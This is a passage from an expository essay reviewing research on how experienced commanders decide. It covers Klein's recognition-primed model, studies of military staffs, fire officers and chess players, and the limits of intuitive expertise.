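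All this takes time, so the model includes a "quick test" for whether to keep thinking. The officer should probably act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be costly, and the situation is unusual or doubtful. On the overpass, the risk of delay was unacceptable because the woman could have slipped at any moment. At the pumping station, all three conditions held for much of the week, and the chiefs deliberated.

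Cohen and colleagues describe a case from the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on a US ship's radar at close range, heading towards the ship at a speed that suggested a military plane, and it did not answer the radio. The tactical action officer suspected an attack. But the aircraft began to circle after two miles and emitted no electronic signals, and neither fitted an attack. The best explanation he could find was that the pilot had come to target the ship and the aircraft's radar had broken, but he admitted this explanation wasn't very good.

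The captain then considered that a friendly pilot with a broken radio might be flying a triangle, the agreed signal for an aircraft returning to the battle group. The path didn't look much like a triangle, so he had to assume the pilot was doing "a spectacularly lousy job" of drawing it. Both explanations required broken equipment, but he found it easier to believe in a clumsy friend than in an attacker who would stop to circle in plain view. He was right, though he also kept watching the aircraft and had weapons made ready in case he was wrong.

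The two men compared explanations, as in Klein's second version, and settled on one instead of averaging them. Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody can plan for an aircraft that is 70% hostile, whereas an officer can use a single story to work out what to expect next. The danger is that a determined person can save almost any story by explaining away the evidence against it. Cohen and colleagues compare each such explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. They give no rule for when to abandon a story, so the officer has to judge.

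The training uses an imaginary, infallible crystal ball to help officers find their hidden assumptions. The ball tells the officer that the conclusion is wrong even though the evidence is true. The officer has to explain how that could be, and then the ball rejects the explanation and asks for another.

One of Klein's examples shows why this might be useful. An Israeli general had to judge whether a Libyan aircraft that had flown off course was on a legitimate flight. It had seemed about to land, then turned away to the west. As Klein tells it, the general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that and could not. He took this as evidence that the flight wasn't legitimate and concluded that the plane had to be forced down. It was an airliner that had lost its way. Klein wrote that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy. The crystal ball is a candidate, because an officer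 using it cannot treat failing to think of an explanation as an answer, though the general may not have had time for it.

Cohen, Freeman and colleagues ran an experimental test of similar training for the Army and reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* that it did not lower officers' confidence in their evaluations. This eases the reasonable worry that officers who learn to attack their own conclusions will stop trusting them and hesitate, though confidence doesn't show that those conclusions are right.

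The recognition/metacognition model is partly a description and partly advice. The researchers based much of the training on differences between more and less experienced officers in the interviews, but the crystal ball is a teaching device, not something they found officers using. They also think these habits make little sense without knowledge of the particular field. For example, the captain could see the circling as a badly flown triangle only because he already knew the signal.

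## Do military commanders choose the same way?

Experienced naval officers seem to choose much as the fire officers did, by working out what kind of situation they face and taking the action that goes with it. Young tank officers in training did this less than half the time. Army staffs planning over several hours also tended to work from one favoured plan, although official procedure was to compare several.

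Researchers can rarely watch commanders in real combat. Athens (1992), in *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup D'oeil*, cautioned that the few studies of military commanders came from training exercises or simulation laboratories. Athens, a Marine major, tried to get closer to it by comparing Klein's model with the memoirs of two generals, Britain's William Slim and Israel's Avraham Adan. He concluded that the model explained a good deal about how the two men sized up a battle, considered options one at a time and imagined the results.

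Memoirs are weak evidence, since a general writing afterwards has good reason to make his decisions look clear. But Athens also noticed that commanders arrive at a battle with predispositions that narrow their choices before anything happens, a point the fireground interviews hadn't brought out. If he is right, a commander's first option may depend as much on these predispositions as on the situation.

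### Tank platoon leaders in training

The leader of a US tank platoon had to direct his own tank and three others at once. Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, studied 21 second lieutenants who were learning this job at Fort Knox, Kentucky. They also interviewed nine instructors, sergeants who had typically commanded tanks for five to eleven years.

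The researchers observed four days of a week-long field exercise. One of them rode in the platoon leader's tank while an instructor rode on the back. After each exercise, the instructor listed the decisions that had been hardest for the student, and the researchers asked both of them about those decisions. They interviewed the students about twenty minutes after the action, so forgetting was much less of a problem than in the fireground study. But the students had just come from a review in which instructors discussed what else they could have done, so some may have remembered weighing alternatives that they only heard about in the review.

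The team collected 57 decision points and could classify 55. At 23 of those 55 (42%), the students recognised the situation and acted, or tried options one at a time. At 14 (25%) they compared explanations of what was happening, and at 18 (33%) they compared possible actions.

Brezovic and colleagues added the last two groups together and reported that the students compared options at 58% of the decision points. That figure overstates the evidence against the recognition-primed model, because Klein's fuller version allows for comparing explanations of a scene. Only the 18 comparisons of actions clearly depart from the model, but they occurred at a third of the decision points, nearly three times the proportion in the fireground study.

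The researchers had expected this, because the students had less experience than anyone they had studied before. A lieutenant who has seen few tank battles has few familiar types to match a new one against. The students' inexperience may also show in the daily figures. They used recognition at six of eleven decision points on the third day of the exercise, three of thirteen on the fourth, when they first faced live opponents, and nine of nineteen on the sixth. The researchers called the share fairly constant, and it is hard to conclude more from so few decisions per day.

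The study can't confirm that experience was the cause. The instructors weren't in command, so the team didn't classify how they would have decided. The instructors also picked the hardest moments, when a beginner is most likely to stop and deliberate.

The interviews did show one difference, in how often the two groups mentioned what the enemy might do. Instructors did so 107 times and students 67 times, though both groups mentioned much the same features of each situation, such as terrain, timing and the position of the tanks. The instructors' interviews were longer, which could explain part of the gap, but instructors mentioned only about 10% more features overall. It seems the students noticed the features of the situation but had more trouble imagining how an opponent would respond to them. This is a problem for mental simulation, because a plan can look workable if the commander imagines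 an enemy who doesn't react.

One student's platoon had to abandon a tank that broke down in an area the enemy was about to fire on. His company commander radioed to ask what he would do about the crew. The student ordered the other three tanks back to fetch them, and the instructor immediately overruled him. The better answer was to stay where the platoon could cover the crew while they escaped on foot.

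Students also relied on memories of particular earlier exercises at nearly half of the decision points, which the fire officers hardly ever did. A beginner's first idea may simply come from the most recent exercise. The memories helped about half the time. In one case, a student remembered an attack across the same ground and pointed his whole platoon at the route the attackers had used. He didn't tell his crews how to withdraw because he assumed they knew the terrain.

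### Officers on AEGIS cruisers

AEGIS cruisers are US Navy warships that defend against air attack. Their officers follow aircraft and ships on screens in the combat information centre. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced AEGIS personnel and analysed 14 incidents based on real problems in the fleet. They used an interview method developed from the one in the fireground study, so the results again depend on what people remembered.

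The team found 183 decisions, and 103 of them (56%) concerned what was happening rather than what to do about it. An officer might have to decide whether an unknown aircraft was hostile, for example, or whether it had turned away in response to a warning. Kaempf and colleagues found that the officers made all of these judgments in one of two ways:

- **Feature matching:** the officer compares what the contact is doing with things they have seen before. An aircraft that climbs steadily along a civilian route at an airliner's speed is probably an airliner.
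- **Story building:** the features don't fit anything familiar, so the officer constructs an explanation that would account for them. The captain in the Gulf of Sidra did this when he decided that a circling aircraft could be a friendly pilot flying a very bad triangle.

Feature matching was far more common than story building in the AEGIS research, at 87% to 12%, according to *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996).

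According to Kaempf and colleagues, the officers came up with 95% of their options through recognition and compared several options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do. At most 80 of the 183 decisions were about what to do, so 5% is at most about four decisions.

Morrison and colleagues describe the same part of the research a little differently. They report that officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a ship may use force. In their account, officers chose the other 6% by working out a more general approach from past experience. The percentages are close, but the descriptions don't match, because working out an approach from experience isn't the same as comparing options.

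The rules matter to the larger question of who supplies the first option. Fire officers mostly drew their actions from their own experience. Naval officers had planned responses written by others, and their skill lay in recognising which one the situation called for. So a commander can make a recognition-primed decision without having thought of the action. But most of the naval officers' work was still judging for themselves what the contact was.

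That judgment could go wrong. Morrison and colleagues report that experienced teams in simulated peacekeeping missions sometimes lost track of the situation. They mixed up the numbers that identified contacts, remembering 7003 as 7033, or recalled a descending aircraft as climbing. Sometimes a team kept its first assessment of a threat for the whole exercise, regardless of new information. Feature matching depends on the officer having the right features in mind, and an officer who has decided a contact is hostile may stop collecting them.

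The Navy started the research programme behind these tests after the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. Some psychologists testified that the crew had expected an attack by an F-14 fighter and had concentrated on signs that fitted this expectation. In 1989, Klein objected that hindsight can turn any error into a bias. If the crew had missed a real F-14, he argued, people would have blamed them for ignoring what they had good reason to expect. He preferred the explanation that the control room hadn't given the crew the information they needed to use their expertise. He is right that calling the error a bias explains little, but the crew's way of recognising threats may still have been flawed, and poor displays and strong expectations could easily have made each other worse.

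Pascual and Henderson observed British command staff in controlled simulations for the UK Defence Research Agency. In his 1997 survey for the Army, Klein listed their work, along with a study of US Navy electronic warfare technicians, among the replications that supported his model. He gave no percentages for either study. Across his own group's studies of experienced people, including firefighters, engineers and brigade planners, he reported that the model accounted for between 50% and 95% of decisions, which means that up to half were made in other ways.

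### Planning over several hours

Klein's group observed an Army brigade planning staff during a five-hour exercise and counted 27 decisions. Only one showed any sign of comparison between options. Unlike a tank commander under fire, who has seconds to act, a staff planning tomorrow's battle has hours, so time pressure is probably not the only reason commanders skip comparison.

In one part of the exercise, the staff had to slow an enemy advance. The operations officer picked a place where the road narrowed in a wood. The plan was to blow a crater in the road, mine the sides and shell the enemy when they stopped or tried to go around. Someone objected that forward observers couldn't direct artillery there, and that mines would be useless without artillery. Another person suggested mines that could be scattered from a distance, but these didn't work among trees. The operations officer only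 then thought of open ground, where the artillery could be effective, and chose a site there.

The staff took one favoured option, looked for its faults and tried to repair it. When the repairs failed, they used what they had learned to choose another. They never listed the possible sites on the map and scored them. Klein thinks they didn't have time to do that for every decision, and his estimates support this. Of the 27 decisions in the five-hour planning session, he estimated that about 20 took less than a minute, another five less than five minutes, and perhaps two longer.

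Still, the staff could have found time for one or two full comparisons, and the choice of site seems like a good candidate for one. The objections to the wood came from people who happened to notice problems. If the wood had been just good enough, nobody would have looked at the open ground or learned that it was better.

The three counts aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that experience matters more than the length of the session:

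| Who | Setting | How often they compared actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tank officers in training | Mock battles | 18 of 55 decisions (33%) |
| Experienced AEGIS personnel | Incidents based on real problems at sea | 5% of decisions about action |
| Brigade planning staff | Five-hour planning exercise | 1 of 27 decisions (4%) |

Klein had expected teams to compare options more often than individuals, because members have to justify their ideas and settle disagreements. He wrote that his group's studies hadn't supported this. One staff is a small sample, though, and the officers at the pumping-station fire held meeting after meeting about their options. Unlike a brigade staff, these fire chiefs had no commander, no shared routine and no familiar kind of problem.

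### A planning procedure built on recognition

Schmitt and Klein used these observations to develop an alternative to the Army's formal process. They presented it in 1999 as the Recognitional Planning Model, drawing mainly on studies of Army, Navy and Marine command posts. They thought it described what experienced planners already did, and wanted staffs to adopt it as a procedure.

It works like this:

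1. The commander, alone or with a few trusted advisers, works out what the mission requires and forms a rough plan at the same time.
2. The staff checks whether the plan is feasible, for example whether there are enough trucks and fuel, and breaks it into tasks for each unit.
3. The commander and staff wargame the plan, which means playing through how the enemy might respond.
4. The staff completes the written order, most of which it should have drafted along the way.

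The staff can go back to an earlier step whenever it finds a problem. In the Army's process, officers are supposed to analyse the mission thoroughly before they think about a plan. The analysis alone had 17 steps at the time. Schmitt and Klein argued that planners come to understand a mission by trying out solutions to it. The operations officer in the brigade exercise learned how much depended on the artillery only after his first site failed.

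| | Army's formal process | Recognitional Planning Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who thinks of the plan | Mostly the staff | The commander, with a few advisers |
| When the commander chooses | Near the end | Early, and provisionally |
| Plans developed | Several, usually three | Usually one, which the staff keeps improving |
| Wargaming | Each plan against the enemy's most likely plan | One plan against several enemy plans |

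The most important difference may be the change in the commander's role. In the formal process, the least experienced people often invent the options and the most experienced person picks one. Schmitt and Klein cite an earlier study in which they and their colleagues found that the commander at a Marine regimental command post produced better options than his staff in a fraction of the time. They favoured the method they were studying, but the result isn't surprising.

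Their model allows comparison. If the staff thinks of a promising alternative while working on the first plan, the commander can have both developed and choose between them. Schmitt and Klein considered this a real choice between a plan that already works and one that might be better, unlike the usual choice between a favourite and two options added as filler.

They also thought that software could take over much of the detailed work of planning, including the documents, but that it was poorly suited to coming up with the plan, which depended on insight and expertise that no procedure could replace. They were writing about the software of 1999, but their argument was also about where a commander's experience is most useful.

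### What happens if the first plan is bad?

Critics of the Recognitional Planning Model worried that a staff could spend hours on a single plan, find that it wouldn't work and have to start again. Schmitt and Klein replied that developing one plan, rejecting it and developing a second still takes less time than developing several and comparing them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plan takes four hours to develop and has an even chance of working. A staff that develops one plan at a time will need two plans, or eight hours, on average. Developing three plans in turn takes twelve hours, before any time spent comparing them. The single-plan method would be slower on average only if each plan had less than a one-in-three chance of working.

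The reply is weaker if the staff is large. Three teams working at once could have three plans ready after four hours. If one plan then failed, the commander would still have two others, instead of none as with a single plan. The saving also depends on finding out early that a plan is bad.

In the exercises Schmitt and Klein observed, a first plan rarely failed completely, and they never saw one fail during wargaming. They concluded that earlier checks had already caught the bad plans, and that wargaming was mainly useful as a rehearsal. The same observations could also mean that a staff doesn't try very hard to break its commander's plan after spending hours on it.

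The case for formal comparison is strongest here. A staff can use mental simulation to judge whether a plan would work, but not whether another would work much better. Simulation can also miss a fault, as it did with the ladder belt on the overpass. A real alternative lets the staff compare the favourite with something, and anyone who prefers the alternative has a reason to look for the favourite's faults. The fillers in a staged briefing can't expose a weak favourite, because the staff chose them to lose.

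Klein accepted part of this in 1989. He wrote that recognition alone couldn't guarantee the best course of action, and that this mattered especially when preparing for the worst an opponent might do. The tank students had trouble with this kind of preparation.

He also thought it risky to let inexperienced personnel "shoot from the hip". A new staff officer with no favourite plan can at least follow the steps.

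A staff also has to coordinate its work. The people handling supply, intelligence, artillery and so on need to know who does what and when. Schmitt and Klein agreed that a staff needs some common procedure, both for teamwork and to show newcomers what to expect. In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, Schmitt goes further and describes the Army's process as less a model of decision making than a way of organising a staff. The need for coordination is a good reason to have a procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure has to include comparing three plans, since the Recognitional Planning Model would coordinate a staff too.

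### Trials in Sweden and at Fort Leavenworth

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish Army officer and researcher, had division-level planning groups in the army use either a variant of the Recognitional Planning Model or the Swedish version of the formal process. The groups using the recognitional variant, who worked from a single plan, finished about 20% faster.

Thunholm also found the faster groups' plans somewhat bolder and better adapted to the situation, while the groups using the formal process tended to stick too closely to standard doctrinal templates. If so, the faster groups' plans were no worse for being made quickly. But a bold plan may just be a risky one, and Thunholm wasn't a neutral judge, since he helped write the manual for the American version of the model. The 20% gain is easier to rely on. It is smaller than one might expect from dropping two of the three plans, which suggests that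 much of a staff's time goes on detailed work that any plan requires.

The Swedish Army adopted a variant of the model, and its National Defence College went over to teaching tactical planning with that alone.

The US Army tried the model at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2003. A brigade-level staff of retired and serving officers trained for two days, then used it in five days of exercises. They estimated, without timing it, that the model took at least 30% less time than the formal process. The staff had come together only for the trial. Many said they had always worked this way. Some also felt that they had rushed the analysis of the mission to get to the plan, which is an obvious danger when the commander already has an idea.

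The Army didn't adopt the model. Schmitt recalls that it caused a small stir at Fort Leavenworth but "didn't stand a chance against Big MDMP", his name for the Army's planning process and the people attached to it.

### What doctrine says

The Marine Corps accepted the theory more readily. Schmitt wrote its 1996 manual on command and control, Marine Corps Doctrinal Publication 6, and included Klein's model in the chapter on theory. He thought "recognition-primed decision" would sound too much like social science to most Marines, so he called it intuitive decision making. The manual officially supports commanders who act on experience without listing alternatives. This differed sharply from Schmitt's training in 1981, when an instructor told new lieutenants that scoring three courses of action was the proven way to decide and that anything else was irresponsible.

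The Army moved in the same direction, but more cautiously. In 2003, some years after the change to its staff manual, it included some ideas from naturalistic decision making in Field Manual 6-0, its manual on command.

Neither service gave up formal planning. The Army's current planning guides still include the comparison step, and the Marines have a similar process with six steps instead of seven. Officers in both services therefore learn both that experienced commanders often decide by recognition and that a staff with enough time should offer them more than one plan.

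## How well does the finding hold up, and when is an expert's first option good?

Experienced commanders probably act without comparing options most of the time, since researchers who filmed them at real emergencies saw much the same pattern that interviewers had reported. The films gave less support to the idea that commanders imagine an action before taking it. How good the first option is depends on who thinks of it. Strong chess players' first ideas are usually sound, but ordinary club players' first ideas aren't clearly better than their second.

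### Can people say how they decided?

The fireground study relies on officers' memories of their own thinking, and an officer could easily have forgotten an option he dropped quickly. He may also have compared options without being aware of it, in which case he couldn't have told an interviewer about it.

Klein and colleagues had some reason to trust the officers' memories. Earlier research had generally found that people describe unusual events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones. The interviewers also took each officer through the incident from different points in time, a technique that had helped eyewitnesses give accurate testimony.

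These arguments support the officers' memories of the fire more strongly than their memories of what they were thinking. Researchers can check an eyewitness's account of an event against film, but they have no comparable record of a person's thoughts.

More interviews can't settle whether commanders consider other options and quickly drop them. Klein's group questioned 17 forest fire commanders about 110 decision points and again found that they decided mostly by recognition, but it used much the same kind of interview. If the method misses options that people drop quickly, it would have missed them both times.

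### What would count as recognition?

A commander who reports no comparison may have been guessing or repeating what he did last week, rather than recognising the situation. The fireground team counted nearly every choice made with one option in mind as recognition, so "recognition" in their results may mean little more than that the commander didn't compare options.

If Klein is right, an officer who has recognised a situation should be able to name the cues that mattered, be surprised when an expectancy fails, and have a better first idea than a beginner would. The interviews contain good examples of cues and surprises, but they can't show whether the first idea was better.

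The model is also hard to refute. Its three versions together cover nearly everything a commander might do except weigh two actions against each other. Even a commander who does that doesn't refute the model, because Klein allowed in his 1997 survey that people sometimes have to compare options and that his model doesn't describe how. The reported share of experienced people's decisions that fit the model ranges from 50% to 95%, and it is unclear how low it would have to fall before anyone gave the model up.

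The foreword to the 1988 report claims that the team had tested the model on firefighters and validated it. But the researchers had built the model from their interviews with firefighters, so they couldn't use the same interviews to test it.

In Klein's defence, a claim about what experienced people usually do can have exceptions and still be informative. Parts of the model could also be proved false. It would be seriously weakened if observations of experienced commanders at work showed that they routinely plan and compare options, or if their first ideas were no better than chance.

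### Watching commanders at work

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by having people talk while they decide. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes put professional city firefighters in command of simulated fires and recorded what they said during each incident. The recordings preserve spoken ideas that a commander might forget before an interview. The study also compared experts with novices, whereas the 1985 interviews had no comparison group. But a commander who is explaining himself to a researcher may deliberate more than he would at a real fire.

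Some evidence suggests that artificial settings do have this effect. Rake and Njå observed and interviewed 22 incident commanders in Norway and Sweden in 2009 and saw very little planning. When they asked 28 commanders about made-up incidents, they found more deliberation.

The best evidence from real emergencies comes from Britain. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders from six fire services and filmed them at 33 incidents. One was a house fire where the commander believed that somebody had been deliberately locked inside. Another was a rush-hour coach crash on a motorway, with more than 60 casualties. Within 24 hours, the commanders watched their own footage and explained what they had been thinking.

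The researchers sorted the commanders' activity into assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying out a plan, which British fire service guidance assumed happen in that order. They counted which activity followed which, ignoring repeats, so that "assess, assess, act, act, plan" became "assess, act, plan". Two of the researchers coded three excerpts independently and agreed on more than 95% of the sequence. The fireground team had not done this kind of check. However, both British coders were fire officers on the same project, so they may have shared assumptions.

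Commanders mostly went straight from assessing to acting. In the first incident filmed with each commander, they did so 78% of the time on average; 50% would have meant that acting and planning were equally likely to come next. The researchers coded an average of about 41 instances of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than six of planning per incident. At 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander's first move after assessing was to act. In 13 incidents, the researchers coded an action before any assessment at the scene, perhaps because the commander had already formed a view from the emergency call.

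Time pressure doesn't seem to explain this pattern. The researchers divided the incidents into eleven that were dangerous and urgent, nine that were dangerous but left time to think, and thirteen that posed little risk. At one of the low-risk incidents, a storm had loosened metal on a roof above an area already closed to the public. The pattern was much the same in all three groups, but each group had so few incidents that the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

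The films are good evidence against the official sequence of assessing, planning and acting, but weaker evidence for Klein's model, because a commander who silently weighed two actions would look the same on film as one who thought of only one. Watching the footage should have helped the commanders remember any such comparison, but they still had to notice and report it.

One result goes against part of the model. The researchers rated whether the commander, just before moving on from assessment, seemed to be noticing things, understanding them, or anticipating what would happen next. Anticipation was the rarest of these before an action. In Klein's model, commanders have expectancies and, when in doubt, imagine an action before ordering it. People can do this silently, so the films may undercount it. But if commanders usually act without looking ahead, they are using the simplest version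 of the model, which has no check. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also raise the possibility of an even simpler process, in which a familiar scene triggers an action the commander has taken in such scenes before, much like a habit.

Experience made less difference than we would expect from the model. Commanders with more years in their current role were no more likely to go directly from assessment to action (the correlation was −0.04). This may be because nearly all of them did so most of the time, and only two of the 23 had spent less than five years in command. However, once they had formed a plan, commanders with more years in the role were more likely to carry it out immediately instead of going back to assess the situation (0.38). At the dangerous and urgent incidents this correlation was 0.90, but a result that high from at most eleven incidents needs to be replicated before anyone relies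 on it.

The commanders' habits may come partly from their training. In a later study, *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey tried to get commanders to plan explicitly so that they could communicate better at incidents. According to the title, the training affected how they made decisions in virtual and simulated emergencies. If so, acting straight after assessing is at least partly a habit that people can change.

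Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not judge whether the commanders' decisions were good. This would have been difficult anyway, because nobody knows how each incident would have gone if the commander had given a different order.

### Grading the first idea

In 1995, Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok used chess to test the claim that an experienced person's first option is usually workable, because researchers can give many chess players the same problem and grade their answers. They showed 16 skilled players four difficult positions each and asked them to think aloud while looking for a good move. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned, even if the player ended up choosing another.

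Afterwards, the players rated every legal move in each position. They rated most of them as poor but their own first ideas as good. Players might well be generous to their own ideas, so the researchers also used an outside standard. The positions came from games that panels of grandmasters had analysed, awarding points to the moves they considered playable. Klein gives these counts:

| | Grandmasters awarded points | No points | Share with points |
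|---|---|---|---|
| First moves the players thought of | 41 | 23 | 64% |
| All legal moves | 20 | 104 | 16% |

If the players had picked legal moves at random, about ten of their 64 first moves would have earned points. Instead, 41 did, which is far too many for luck. In the earlier calculation of how long it takes to check options one at a time, the chance that an option works mattered most. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each check needs about 31 seconds on average to find a playable move at the players' 64% success rate, and about two minutes at the 16% expected from random picks.

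Random choice is easy to beat, however, because many legal moves in chess are plainly pointless. A fairly weak player could do better than chance by avoiding those. The result shows that skilled players' first ideas are much better than chance, but not how much of the advantage comes from experience.

Of the 64 first moves, 23 (36%) earned no points. As Klein says, the study confirms that first options are usually satisfactory, but a person who always acted on the first idea would have gone wrong in more than a third of these positions. The positions were difficult, so the error rate in everyday situations is probably lower. Even so, avoiding such errors depends heavily on the check that is supposed to follow recognition, and the British films showed little sign of it.

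Klein also argues that people needn't worry much about comparing options. If one is clearly better, they can see it without elaborate analysis, and if two are so close that choosing is hard, it usually won't matter much which one they take. This seems right when people have thought of both options. It doesn't apply when they have thought of only one, because the missing option might be far better, as the rope would have been in the overpass case.

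### Taking the first

In 2003, Johnson and Raab proposed a similar rule of thumb called "take the first", in which experienced people think of options roughly in order of quality, stop after a few, and pick the first. Unlike in Klein's model, people do produce several options, so researchers can check whether a later one would have been better. Johnson and Raab tested the idea with handball players, who saw a situation from a game, gave their immediate choice, listed other options and then named the best. Experts in this research typically stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60% of the time.

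People may choose their first option because it is the best or because they have become attached to it. Telling these apart requires grading the options. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, did this with 34 chess players, most of whom they recruited at a European university championship. They grouped the players by Elo rating, which is based on a player's results against other rated players. Ten players were rated below 2,000, fourteen were between 2,000 and 2,399, and ten masters were at 2,400 or higher.

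Each player saw four positions. Two had a tactical solution, an immediate blow that the player has to spot, and two needed a long-term plan. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and either keep or change their first choice. Two grandmasters, with the help of a chess engine, graded the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

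The players came up with about three moves on average, and the quality fell from the first to the second to the third. Masters chose better moves than the players just below them, both at first and at the end. With four more minutes, the players below master level improved their moves, but the masters did not. The weaker players had the most trouble with tactical positions, especially when they had to choose quickly.

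The study may understate how much masters gain from thinking for longer than 15 seconds. They may have had little room to improve on a five-point scale, and they had already committed themselves in writing before the four minutes began. Fifteen seconds is also long enough for a master to look at more than one move, so the fast choice wasn't necessarily the first idea. Other chess research has found that extra thinking improves people's choices, and that stronger players are better at both searching through possible continuations and recognising patterns.

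Medvegy and colleagues had also expected masters to produce fewer options than the others, but they didn't find a significant difference. So if masters had an advantage at this step, it was in the quality of the moves they thought of.

In March 2026, Raab, Klenk and colleagues, including Medvegy, published a larger study with weaker players, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. They gave the same four positions to 92 members of the German chess community in an online survey. They aimed for an average Elo rating below 2,000, though the online ratings the players reported were often higher. Most were regular players with years of practice rather than novices.

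For the lower-rated players, the first move was not clearly better than later ones, yet their quick choices were no worse than the ones they made after thinking. These players may have had a few ideas of similar quality and been unable to tell which was best, so they lost little by taking the first. Raab and colleagues concluded that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill.

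Both studies used the same four positions, one of which has six good moves, so they don't justify treating any particular rating as the threshold. If there is a threshold, it matters for fire officers and soldiers, because they have no equivalent of an Elo rating to show who has reached it. The fireground team had to use rank and years of service instead, but long experience doesn't guarantee skill, since a chess player can play for twenty years and remain at 1,800.

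### What experience has to be like

Klein's view of experts seems to conflict with the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in the 1970s that people making uncertain judgments rely on mental shortcuts and make predictable mistakes. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research since then and describes people falling short of ideal judgment even when their information is accurate. Klein had already replied in 1997 that experienced people do not show the sorts of bias that researchers find under restricted laboratory conditions. The two sides had largely studied different people doing different things.

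Kahneman and Klein eventually worked on the disagreement together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where the cues a person can observe are reliably connected to what happens next. The person must also have learned those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without both conditions, a person may still have strong intuitions that are occasionally right, but there is no good reason to trust them. Kahneman and Klein warned against relying on confidence instead, because people also feel confident in fields where nobody can predict much.

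This changes Klein's earlier advice. In 1989 he suggested that recognition suits people who are experienced, short of time, and facing changing conditions and unclear goals, while comparison suits people who are new to the job, have time, must justify the choice, have to settle a conflict, or need the best possible answer. Changing conditions and unclear goals make formal comparison harder, but they also make it harder to learn from experience. A commander may therefore have no time to compare options and no good reason to trust recognition.

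Firefighting provides fairly good conditions for learning to make sound first choices. Fire follows physical laws, and the commander faces no opponent trying to deceive them. A commander who sends in a hose crew usually knows within minutes whether it is working. House fires are also similar enough that an officer sees the same type many times.

The feedback has gaps, though. The commander who never considered spraying through the back windows doesn't find out whether that would have been faster. Most officers get no practice with rare events, such as a floor collapsing over a hidden basement fire. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues point out that British crews have been attending fewer incidents and will probably get less practice in future, so an officer's years of service may come to represent less practice than they did for the men Klein interviewed in 1985.

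**Air defence** is more mixed. Airliners follow routes and climb steadily, so officers on warships get plenty of practice recognising them. Attackers are rare and have good reason to disguise themselves. Officers also often get no feedback, because most unidentified aircraft fly on and nobody learns what the pilot intended.

When attacks are rare, even an officer with excellent judgment can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one unidentified aircraft in 1,000 means to attack, and that the officer is right 95% of the time about attackers and harmless aircraft alike. Out of 10,000 aircraft, ten are attackers, and he spots nine or ten of them. He also mistakes about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones for attackers. An aircraft that looks hostile to him therefore has only about a 2% chance of being hostile. So a pattern that works well in exercises, where attacks are common, could be badly misleading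 on patrol.

Large-scale war is the hardest case. Kahneman and Klein thought that warfare, like poker, could be uncertain and still regular enough for good moves to improve the odds. Some parts of it are regular, such as how long a column needs to cross a bridge or how much fuel a tank battalion burns in a day. An enemy general's reactions are much less regular, and he will try to exploit any pattern he notices.

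Getting enough practice is the bigger problem. Few officers command a division in more than one war. The result of a decision may take days to appear, and by then the weather, the enemy and other people's decisions have all affected it. Exercises give faster feedback, but they teach officers to beat the people who designed or played the enemy. In 1997 Klein expected the Army to face more kinds of missions, with commanders rushed into battle knowing less about the situation. He concluded that they would have to rely more on their decision skills. But by the conditions he agreed to in 2009, commanders' first ideas deserve less trust in those circumstances.

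A commander's recognition can be more reliable for some judgments than for others. The same officer might be right to trust his sense of when a unit is exhausted but not his sense of what the enemy will do tomorrow.

### How recognition goes wrong

A commander can misjudge a situation at the start and then keep to that judgment. Teams on AEGIS cruisers sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat for a whole exercise. One reason may be what Allred and colleagues describe as the "continued influence effect", in which false information keeps affecting a person's judgments even after it has been corrected. If a first report says that a building is empty and a second report withdraws this, the commander may still be slower to order a search. Most research on false information concerns members of the public reading claims and headlines, so it can only suggest what might happen to an officer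 at a fire.

Commanders in the British films did at least reassess after about 90% of their actions. But reassessing helps only if the commander is open to reading the situation differently. The captain at the laundry-chute fire changed his whole plan when his crews reported that the flames had passed them. A less alert officer could have taken the same report as a reason to send the hoses up another floor.

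An officer can also persist too long with an attack that isn't working. It is rarely clear that an attack has failed. The flames die down and come back, as they did above the hidden basement fire, and each time the crew can reasonably think that a little more water will put the fire out. The plastics-factory commander avoided this because he knew how soon the smoke should change colour if his hoses were reaching the seat of the fire. A commander with no such deadline has to keep judging whether the attack is failing or just slow. Anticipation was rare in the British films, which is worrying because an officer has to expect something before he can notice that it hasn't happened.

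Finally, an expert can mistake a new problem for a familiar one. Psychologists have long suspected that knowledge hinders new ideas as well as helping them. Bilalić et al. (2008) trace this suspicion to William James, who wrote of "skilled automata", and to later writers who thought creativity begins with breaking a habit.

In the opening chapter of the 1993 book that Klein edited, Orasanu and Connolly describe a medical case that shows how this can happen to several competent people in a row. A 45-year-old banker woke one night with terrible pain in the lower left side of his face. An emergency room doctor knew that he was under stress at work and suspected a psychological cause. When the attacks returned, a dentist replaced two bad fillings, although they were on the right side. Another dental specialist then did a root canal on a third tooth. The attacks kept getting worse until he saw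 a neurologist, who recognised trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes and prescribed a drug that stopped the pain within two weeks.

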